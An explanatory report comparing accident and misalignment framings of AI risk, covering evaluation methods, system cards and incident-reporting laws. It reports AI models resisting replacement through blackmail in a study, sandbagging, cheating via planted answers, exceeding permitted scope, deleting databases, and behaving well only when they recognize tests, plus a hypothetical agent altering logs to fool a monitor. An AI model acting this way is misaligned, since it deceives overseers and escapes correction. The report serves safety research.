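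Perrow would probably have accepted the plan's ban on AI in situations with extreme stakes. The ban resembles his own advice to scale back or abandon some technologies, and it works even if every other precaution fails. He would have had more doubts about shields, which add parts, and about staged testing if engineers test one agent at a time.

The objection is a good reason to study how groups of AI systems fail together, since engineers have less experience with that than with almost anything else on the list of mistakes. It does not show that severe mistakes are as likely as severe misalignment.

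### Can fixing one problem make the other worse?

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha and colleagues argue that harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence call for different research, and that the two kinds of research can conflict. Their main example is reducing hallucination, which curbs misinformation but might also help a model scheme against its overseers or "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test).

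How developers reduce hallucination determines whether this conflict is real. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 with confident falsehoods. One team trains it to admit uncertainty, and it then declines 15 questions it used to get wrong and 5 it used to get right. Another team teaches the original model the correct answers to 15 of the questions it got wrong.

| | Correct answers | Falsehoods | Declined |
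|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Model trained to admit uncertainty | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Model taught more facts | 95 | 5 | 0 |

Both teams cut falsehoods by three-quarters, but only the second team added to its model's knowledge. The first team's change would do little to help a scheming model, beyond making it better at predicting when its plans might fail. Even the second team's change may be harmless if the new facts are about medieval history, but less so if they are about how the company monitors its models.

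A more capable model can also hallucinate more. Jha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5, and cite this as a case where a developer might improve a model's mathematics but make it less accurate elsewhere. So a lower hallucination rate does not by itself indicate a more dangerous model.

Situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and where it is operating, is a much better example of a conflict. The Claude agent that destroyed a live database in July 2026 had mistaken it for a test version. A model better at telling the two apart would make fewer such errors. But the same skill could help a model detect when researchers are testing it and behave well only then. Recognizing whether a database is real is nearly the same task as recognizing whether a situation is real, so it may be hard to teach a model one without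 the other. Jha and colleagues suggest measuring whether the ability to sandbag increases with situational awareness.

Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable creates a similar conflict, because it may please users but also teach the model to hide its intentions. Google's accidental penalty illustrated this risk.

The tension appears even within Google DeepMind's plan, where greater capability is both a major remedy for mistakes and one of the three ingredients of deceptive alignment. Shah and colleagues do not conclude that developers should hold capability back. They expect better AI to improve monitoring too, so the outcome depends partly on whether monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch.

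Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare and that most safety work helps everyone. They agree that some of it does. Filtering harmful material out of training data could reduce both social harms and the risk of a takeover with little loss of useful abilities, and outside testing of models could have similarly broad benefits. But they reply that tests measure different things, so an official worried about demographic bias might end up ordering a test of whether a model can copy itself. They think anyone who claims the goals are broadly compatible has to argue for it.

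The example about tests is weaker than the one about situational awareness. An official who orders the wrong test wastes money and attention but doesn't make models more biased. A larger budget would pay for both tests, but it wouldn't stop one skill from serving two purposes. The conflict therefore looks real for a few abilities, above all situational awareness, but is much less convincing as a general rule about making AI more competent.

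### A shared agenda in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus includes both concerns without favouring either. It followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. It follows the principle of defence in depth, with research on assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them after release, and helping society cope when those measures all fail.

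The part on development follows what the report calls "the classic safety engineering framework", in which engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and then verify that it meets the specification. In the glossary, *validation* answers the question "did I build the right system?" and *verification* answers "did I build the system right?" Validation could catch the grid agent's bad reward and verification could catch its missing record, so a single engineering process can look for both faults, as long as nobody skips validation.

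The parts on control and risk assessment go beyond ordinary engineering because they account for the possibility that a system works against its testers. Some models can now detect when researchers are testing them, and the contributors regard behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. They want tests that still work on a model that understates its abilities, and ways to check the AI systems that companies increasingly use to oversee other AI systems.

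For AI agents in the economy, the priorities look more like accident prevention. They include confining agents to limit the effects of their mistakes, and closing the gap between how reliable agents look in tests and how reliable they are at work. The contributors present this research as good for business because doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to fund it than to fund research on a model that might deceive its testers.

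A companion report on agents lists ten principles, several of which would help under either framing. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Practice is less mature for other principles, especially those about several agents working together. This supports Perrow's objection, because he would expect the worst mistakes when agents interact, and the ordinary engineering meant to handle mistakes is least developed there.

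The contributors made societal resilience, the fourth area, a separate heading in 2026 because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Preparing for incidents does not require settling which framing is right, just as a hospital with a backup generator can keep working after a power failure, whatever caused it.

An agenda that so many people can sign shows that the two kinds of research can belong to one programme, but a funder with money for only one project would still need a way to compare the dangers.

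### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attempted such a comparison with a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. The panel of 272 rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate for a world that carries on as usual and another for a world that makes practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

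Two of the 24 risks come close to the two framings. For "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the average estimate was about 17 percent under business as usual and 9 percent with the extra efforts. For "lack of capability or robustness", it was between 5 and 10 percent with the extra efforts. The experts therefore treated unreliable AI as more than a minor nuisance, and with these reasonable precautions they put the two dangers in roughly the same range.

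These figures are opinions and are probably high. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about (125 rated the first risk and 127 the second), and people may choose to study a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than the "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's plan, so the panel's view of unreliable AI does not directly contradict the company's decision to leave mistakes out of the plan.

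The ratings also don't show where research would do the most good, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies work. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell by nearly half with the extra efforts, one of the larger drops in the study. This might suggest that the problem is fairly tractable, though the drop may partly reflect the high starting point, which left more room to fall. The experts who commented on the problem were mostly sceptical of present remedies, and one complained that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals emerge.

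Much of the disagreement was about the word "goals". One expert thought that no released AI tool was advanced enough to create its own goals. Another thought that any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Someone who reads "goals" this way may give a low rating but still expect badly designed rewards to cause a lot of damage.

A third expert called that reading too anthropomorphic. If a coding agent deletes a table in a live database to complete one of its own subtasks, this expert counted the subtask as a goal of the AI's that conflicts with a human one. The deletion might cost a small company a few thousand dollars, but in a national database of air passengers it would cause "mayhem". A fourth expert expected many limited systems, each with a narrow goal such as making a profit or running a power grid, and so gave more weight to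 medium-sized harms than to a single catastrophe.

The panel received a definition whose title refers to an AI system's "own goals" but whose text includes behaviour that people accidentally introduce during design, such as reward hacking. The average of 17 percent therefore combines estimates of rather different events.

The other category has the same problem. One expert blamed most failures of current systems on brittleness and gave sycophancy as an example, but Shah and colleagues class sycophancy as misalignment. A funder who allocated money in proportion to the panel's ratings could therefore pay for the same research on sycophancy under either heading.

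## How each framing designs an evaluation

Research on sycophancy can be funded under either framing, but the two lead to different tests. Researchers who regard sycophancy as a defect will want to know how often it occurs in ordinary conversations, so they need a large sample of normal use. If they suspect instead that the model has learned to seek approval, they will want to know what it does when honesty could lose it that approval, such as a good rating from a user who is proud of a bad plan. That situation may be rare in normal use, so they have to create it.

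### Counting failures

Accident testing follows the first approach. A tester draws tasks from the conditions a system will face, runs the system on them, and divides the failures by the number of trials. If there are no failures, the tester still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. Suppose an agent that runs an electricity grid gets through 3,000 independent trials without overloading a line. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke:

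(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is roughly −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, an agent that makes 100,000 decisions a day could fail 100 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million decisions would take 3 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use. Three thousand runs on mild spring days would be weak evidence of how the agent performs in a heat wave.

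Driverless cars come close to meeting these conditions, because companies can count crashes on the roads where people use the cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles in five US cities, through June 2026, with a benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, or 82 percent fewer.

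Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could by chance be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. The evidence is weaker still for rarer events. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a particular kind of disaster, we could conclude only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles.

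The company did this analysis itself, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results are good evidence about roads like those.

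### Measuring an agent's reliability

An AI agent's work is more varied than a taxi's, so a single failure rate leaves out a lot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore measures four things separately.

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of the runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)².
- *Robustness* to faults is the agent's accuracy when tools break, divided by its normal accuracy.
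- *Predictability* is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
- *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how serious the violations are.

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 for consistency, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the measure, like error-incoherence, has to be read alongside accuracy.

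The severity score is harder to defend, because a disastrous violation can lower it only slightly when the others are minor. It gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a major one 1, averages the weights over the tasks with a violation, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose two agents each break a rule on 10 of 1,000 tasks. One commits ten minor violations and scores 0.75. The other commits nine minor violations and one major one, wiping a company's live database, and scores 0.675.

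*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the severity of agents' failures is often "heavy-tailed", meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An average over a modest sample can therefore easily miss the failures that do most of the damage. The paper also recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result, because an agent might fix the bug it was given but leave a password exposed on the way. The ranking of agents can change depending on which tasks are used or which judge grades the results.

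### Building a temptation

More trials would eventually catch rare failures of this kind, provided that the agent behaves the same way in all of them. The optimizer framing gives a reason to doubt that it will, since a system with an unwanted goal might behave well on ordinary tasks because doing so serves the goal. Researchers therefore create situations in which the goal and the instructions would lead to different behaviour. They offer a shortcut, put an obstacle in the way of the task, or make it seem that nobody is watching. These tests, which include the shutdown tests, measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

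OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes several more tests. In one, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and it fails if it looks for a way around it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra.

In another test, the testers took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby equipment that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that copy took real effort but was easier than solving the problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs.

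The testers chose nearly impossible problems because models are more likely to cheat when honest attempts fail. These percentages are therefore not accident rates, and the 55.4 percent does not show how often Sol would cheat on ordinary work. It is useful mainly for comparing two models tested on the same problems.

Safety engineers also test things under extreme conditions, for example by loading a bridge far beyond its normal traffic. But a bridge carries the load the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

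### When a model recognizes the test

The rule of three depends on that indifference. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and knows in deployment that it is not being tested. Then only the trials it failed to recognize as tests are evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

| Share of 3,000 clean trials that the model recognized | Trials that count | Upper limit on the failure rate in real use |
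|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Half | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| All | 0 | none |

If the model recognized every test, a million more clean trials would not help. The middle rows are also too optimistic if the most tempting scenarios are the easiest to recognize. This seems likely because those scenarios tend to be the most contrived.

Current models often recognize tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Models probably recognize tests more often than their written reasoning shows. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognized evaluations and did not always put this into words.

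Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 received a score meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction.

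In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside researcher, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting where it was known to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it).

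The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a cruder signal than what a model infers on its own. Still, the experiment measures an effect for which the audit scores give only indirect evidence, and repeating it across hundreds of environments would cost a large company very little. Earlier, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

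A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have been given internet access by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside software projects, all of them simulated. It often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that it was, the result would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. AISI had not settled this question, and it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

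When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Under the accident framing, we would expect this drop if the model had mostly been unsure of the rules. But in a subset of runs chosen as likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered its permitted scope every time and still often exceeded it.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of this type is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the main scenario, a model managed a company's email and had instructions to pursue a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails it read showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it with another model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval.

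Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 percent of the time.

The researchers then varied the scenario. When the company's plans did not conflict with the models' goal and nobody threatened to replace them, the models almost never did anything harmful. Either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement alone was enough to make some models behave harmfully. Explicit instructions against harmful behaviour reduced it but did not stop it, which is hard to explain as simple ignorance of the rules.

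In another variation, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is weaker evidence than comparing runs with and without an added line in the prompt, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, and whatever made it suspicious might also have made it cautious.

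These rates don't predict how often an AI office assistant will blackmail someone. The researchers had closed off the less harmful options and put the secret next to the threat, so blackmail was the obvious next step for a model that was merely continuing a familiar kind of story. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Later models made the test hard to use. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version, explaining that the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it, had often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many variants of three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model recognized them even when it did not say so.

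Misbehaviour in more recent models tends to be less dramatic. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping. Under Google DeepMind's definition, that awareness would make such an action misalignment rather than a mistake, even though the model had no plan of its own.

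### Lessons from ape language research

A month after the blackmail study, researchers at AISI published a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several of those projects had reported that apes could converse in signs. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of Nim, a chimpanzee he had raised to teach him sign language, and found that teachers had often prompted the signs that seemed spontaneous.

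Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on ape language and on AI scheming: researchers read human traits into the animals or models, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. Weak controls add to the problem because researchers can't tell whether a model is pursuing a goal or following a cue in the prompt, as the chimpanzee Nim followed cues from his teachers.

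The complaint about language applies well to the blackmail study. Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), describes models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and compares them to a trusted colleague who turns against the company. It attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rules out confusion or error. The experiment supports a plainer statement that makes no claim about the models' minds. The models sent a threatening email in most runs when the messages described a replacement and a conflict, and almost never when they described neither.

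The complaint about controls applies less well to the study, which included a version without the pressures and reported rates for every model. Newer tests go further. Apollo had Astra label data in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that bad data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its rate under that prompt was below 0.015 percent, though the doubt about test recognition still applies. AISI's own hacking test also compared two versions of one instruction and counted the results, which is much closer to what its researchers had asked for than a striking transcript.

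An anecdote can be worth reporting, like the near misses that James Reason wanted hospitals to collect. One run in which a model sends a threat proves that the model can do so in that setting, and a developer should want to know. One run doesn't show how common the behaviour is, or that it would occur without the same cues.

The criticism about theory is the hardest to answer. In accident testing, real use determines what to sample, so testers can learn how taxis perform in Phoenix by driving them around Phoenix. Nobody has a list of all the temptations a model might meet, so testers can't sample them at random, and a model that resists twenty invented ones might not resist the next. A theory of how models acquire goals would help testers choose, but for now they rely mainly on imagination and past incidents. OpenAI, for example, designed its planted-answer test after an incident involving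 the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models had been working on similar problems.

### How companies sort their tests

System cards now contain both kinds of test, but the companies divide them differently. Detailed alignment assessments are a recent addition. Anthropic first included one with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and that November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

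OpenAI's card for Astra has separate sections for robustness (resistance to attackers), hallucinations and alignment. The alignment section includes some tests that a safety engineer would recognize. Agents work in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and the testers count unauthorized purchases, leaks and deletions. Sol had a bad outcome in 18.8 percent of these tasks, but in 8.0 percent when given a policy stating when to ask for approval. Much of its "misalignment" therefore seems to have come from unclear permissions. Astra's rate was 3.4 percent without the policy and 3.0 percent with it.

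Anthropic divides the categories differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts malicious requests and hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent under the heading "agentic safety". For Sonnet 5, the company reported hallucination and sycophancy under alignment. The alignment chapter of the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 contains reward hacking, impossible tasks, honesty and behaviour during pilot use, according to the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A false statement can thus count as a factual error at one company and as an alignment result at another, so a reader can't compare the companies by comparing their alignment chapters.

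Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sorts frontier risks by who causes the harm. It puts biological weapons, hacking and manipulation under misuse, and the alignment assessment, which tests for cheating and overreach, under loss of control. The misuse chapter also discusses whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them, because a model that hid its knowledge of biology would also invalidate an ordinary capability test.

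OpenAI also tried to combine the two approaches by using real work as the test. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model continue from there with simulated tools. An automated monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 level 3 flags, which mark actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. Neither received a level 4 flag, which indicates a broader misaligned plan.

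By the rule of three, the rate of level 4 flags on such tasks is below about one in 18,000. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, so the simulation was not fully realistic. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Stated recognition of the evaluation therefore does not explain the improvement, although unstated recognition still could. The monitor would also have to be able to detect a broader plan, and OpenAI reports that only false alarms and synthetic tests of the monitor had ever triggered level 4.

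Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from several claims about misalignment rather than reducing the risk to a failure rate. These include the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

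## How laws and company rules define a dangerous event

When a model misbehaves during a company's own tests, outsiders learn of it only if someone discloses it, and the company may have commercial reasons not to. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have therefore listed events that AI developers must report. The lists set different thresholds. Some entries require a death or other harm, as accident reporting usually does, while others apply once a model deceives its developer. Some related duties begin as soon as a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

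### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

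The definition of a serious incident does not depend on why the system acted as it did. Because it covers any "incident" as well as "malfunctioning", it can include harm from a system that worked exactly as its developers trained it to. Authorities can therefore demand a report without first establishing what the model knew, which is a considerable practical advantage. The drawback is that nobody would have to report a serious incident if a model repeatedly tried to disable its safeguards but caused no harm.

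Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators would need the original system to find out whether an agent lacked a maintenance record or had one and overloaded the line anyway.

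The reporting article has a start date of 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It is unclear how far the reporting duty applies before those dates.

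### The EU code for general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports (2025) leaves the most capable general-purpose models to a separate article of the EU AI Act. That article requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details for companies that sign it.

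The Act ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider can come under the code before its model has harmed or deceived anyone. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code defines this as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. Unreliability is not on that list, but "lack of performance reliability" is on a longer list of tendencies that could contribute to systemic risks in general.

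The code's rules on incidents look more like accident investigation. A company has to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and report any related pattern, including data on near misses. James Reason would have wanted a separate report for a near miss, but the code does not require one.

One reporting deadline in the code may apply even without injury or damage. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model contributed to, including one in which the model copies its own weights (the numbers that determine how it works) out of secure storage. Such a breach is not among the four results listed in the Act, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A company whose model copied itself somewhere harmless could therefore argue that it had no serious incident to report, although the code was clearly written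 with such a case in mind.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Any of four events qualifies:

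- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

Only the item on deception can apply before any harm occurs. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. California's lawmakers had considered a broader law, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that amendments limited the items on weights and loss of control to cases involving death or injury.

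A model might deceive its developer by deliberately doing badly on a test of its biology knowledge. The exception for evaluations probably would not cover this, because the test was designed to measure knowledge, not to elicit deception. The developer might therefore have to report it.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

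This definition leaves out most mistakes, however deadly. If an unsupervised AI system killed 60 hospital patients by misplacing a decimal point, the death toll would be high enough, but a person who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder. California's list therefore fits misuse and the optimizer framing much better than the accident framing.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same words but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. The "reasonable belief" standard is most useful for deception, because a developer may never be certain why a model altered a record.

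Both states also impose duties that cover a model's capabilities before any harm occurs. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, though they choose their own thresholds. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assessed this risk in models they use internally.

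Neither state defines "loss of control". Apollo Research complains that lawmakers and companies use the phrase without a shared understanding that anyone could act on. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the concerns behind the phrase range from a model rapidly copying itself out of a company to people gradually losing power. Laws that measure catastrophe by a single incident would be hard to apply to a gradual loss of power, or to structural risk, where no one event or developer is decisive.

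### One blackout under each definition

Suppose utilities in Europe, California and New York all use the grid agent whose reward covers only power delivered at peak hours. The agent runs on a frontier model, whose developer monitors the agent's actions. Before release, a test designed to check whether the model could evade monitoring found that it could. Once in use, the agent alters its log so that the developer's monitor will not stop it from overloading a line. The line burns out, the power fails for 12 hours, and a patient at home dies when a ventilator stops.

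| What happens | EU "serious incident" | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test finds that the model can evade monitoring | No | No incident, but the developer has to assess the risk of loss of control | No incident, but a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| The agent alters the log | No | No separate report, even if someone catches it in time | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
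| The line burns out and the power fails | Only if the damage to property is serious, or the disruption is serious and irreversible | Same test, with a deadline of 15 or 2 days | The blackout alone is not enough |
| The patient dies | Yes, within 10 days | Yes, within 10 days | Yes, if this counts as loss of control |

The EU column assumes that the agent counts as a high-risk system, and New York's law would apply only from January.

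The altered log is the event that would most worry someone who favours the optimizer framing, and only the two American laws could require a report of it. The developer would also have to notice the change and judge how serious it was. A company could argue that an agent hiding an overload endangers one power line and not 50 lives. The item on deception covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply if the agent had deceived the utility instead.

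If the agent that never had the maintenance record overloaded the same line and the same patient died, the European duty would be unchanged, because the death and its link to the system would be the same. In California and New York, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because this agent deceived nobody and its operators could have stopped it at any time.

These differences will affect the evidence that governments collect. A European authority would receive reports about both agents, while an American one would receive mostly cases of deception, evasion and misuse. Anyone who used the American reports to compare the two framings would find few plain accidents, because the law does not require companies to report them. The agents that deleted live databases in April and July 2026 would probably be missing from those reports, because nobody reported an injury in either case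 and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion.

### Unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions"

The International AI Safety Report 2026 puts both kinds of agent under the heading "malfunctions", separate from malicious use. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report's advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

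A summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". One kind is reliability problems, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, which no combination of current methods eliminates. The other is loss of control, which could occur if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities but are not yet very capable of them, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

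The report makes no policy recommendations, but its categories suggest a way to divide regulators' work. To prevent malicious use, a regulator would try to keep dangerous abilities away from certain people. A malfunction involves no such person, so the regulator would focus on the developer's testing, monitoring and safeguards. One agency could sensibly receive reports of both kinds of malfunction, since nobody may know at first why an agent burnt out a line.

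The agency may then test for both in the same way. Counting errors on ordinary tasks can detect invented facts, but it can miss a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test. "Malfunction" also suggests a departure from the design, whereas the agent with the bad reward did what its training encouraged. California's lawmakers used similar language when they attributed catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions". Their only example of a malfunction was loss of control, and their definitions left out most other malfunctions.

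### Kinne's objection

A regulator with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each kind of malfunction. The "hot mess" research found that models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer. Kinne (2026), who works on research risk and compliance at Harvard, argued in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that this finding does not justify shifting the focus to accidents.

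Her main argument is that the researchers needed tasks with known right answers, but organizations use AI in changing situations where nobody has those answers. Consistency on the researchers' tasks is therefore poor evidence of how a system will fail in a hospital or a bank. She adds that reviewers at a machine-learning conference check whether the mathematics is right, not whether it supports a conclusion about governance.

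She also thinks the measure misses a kind of failure she calls *epistemic drift*, in which a model keeps passing its tests and giving consistent answers, but the answers gradually become less accurate. Organizations often validate a system once and then assume it will stay reliable, even though each update may change it.

Kinne is right that the finding cannot justify the shift, since the experiments could not have detected a goal that a model had reason to hide. But she is a little unfair to the researchers, who also warned about flawed objectives.

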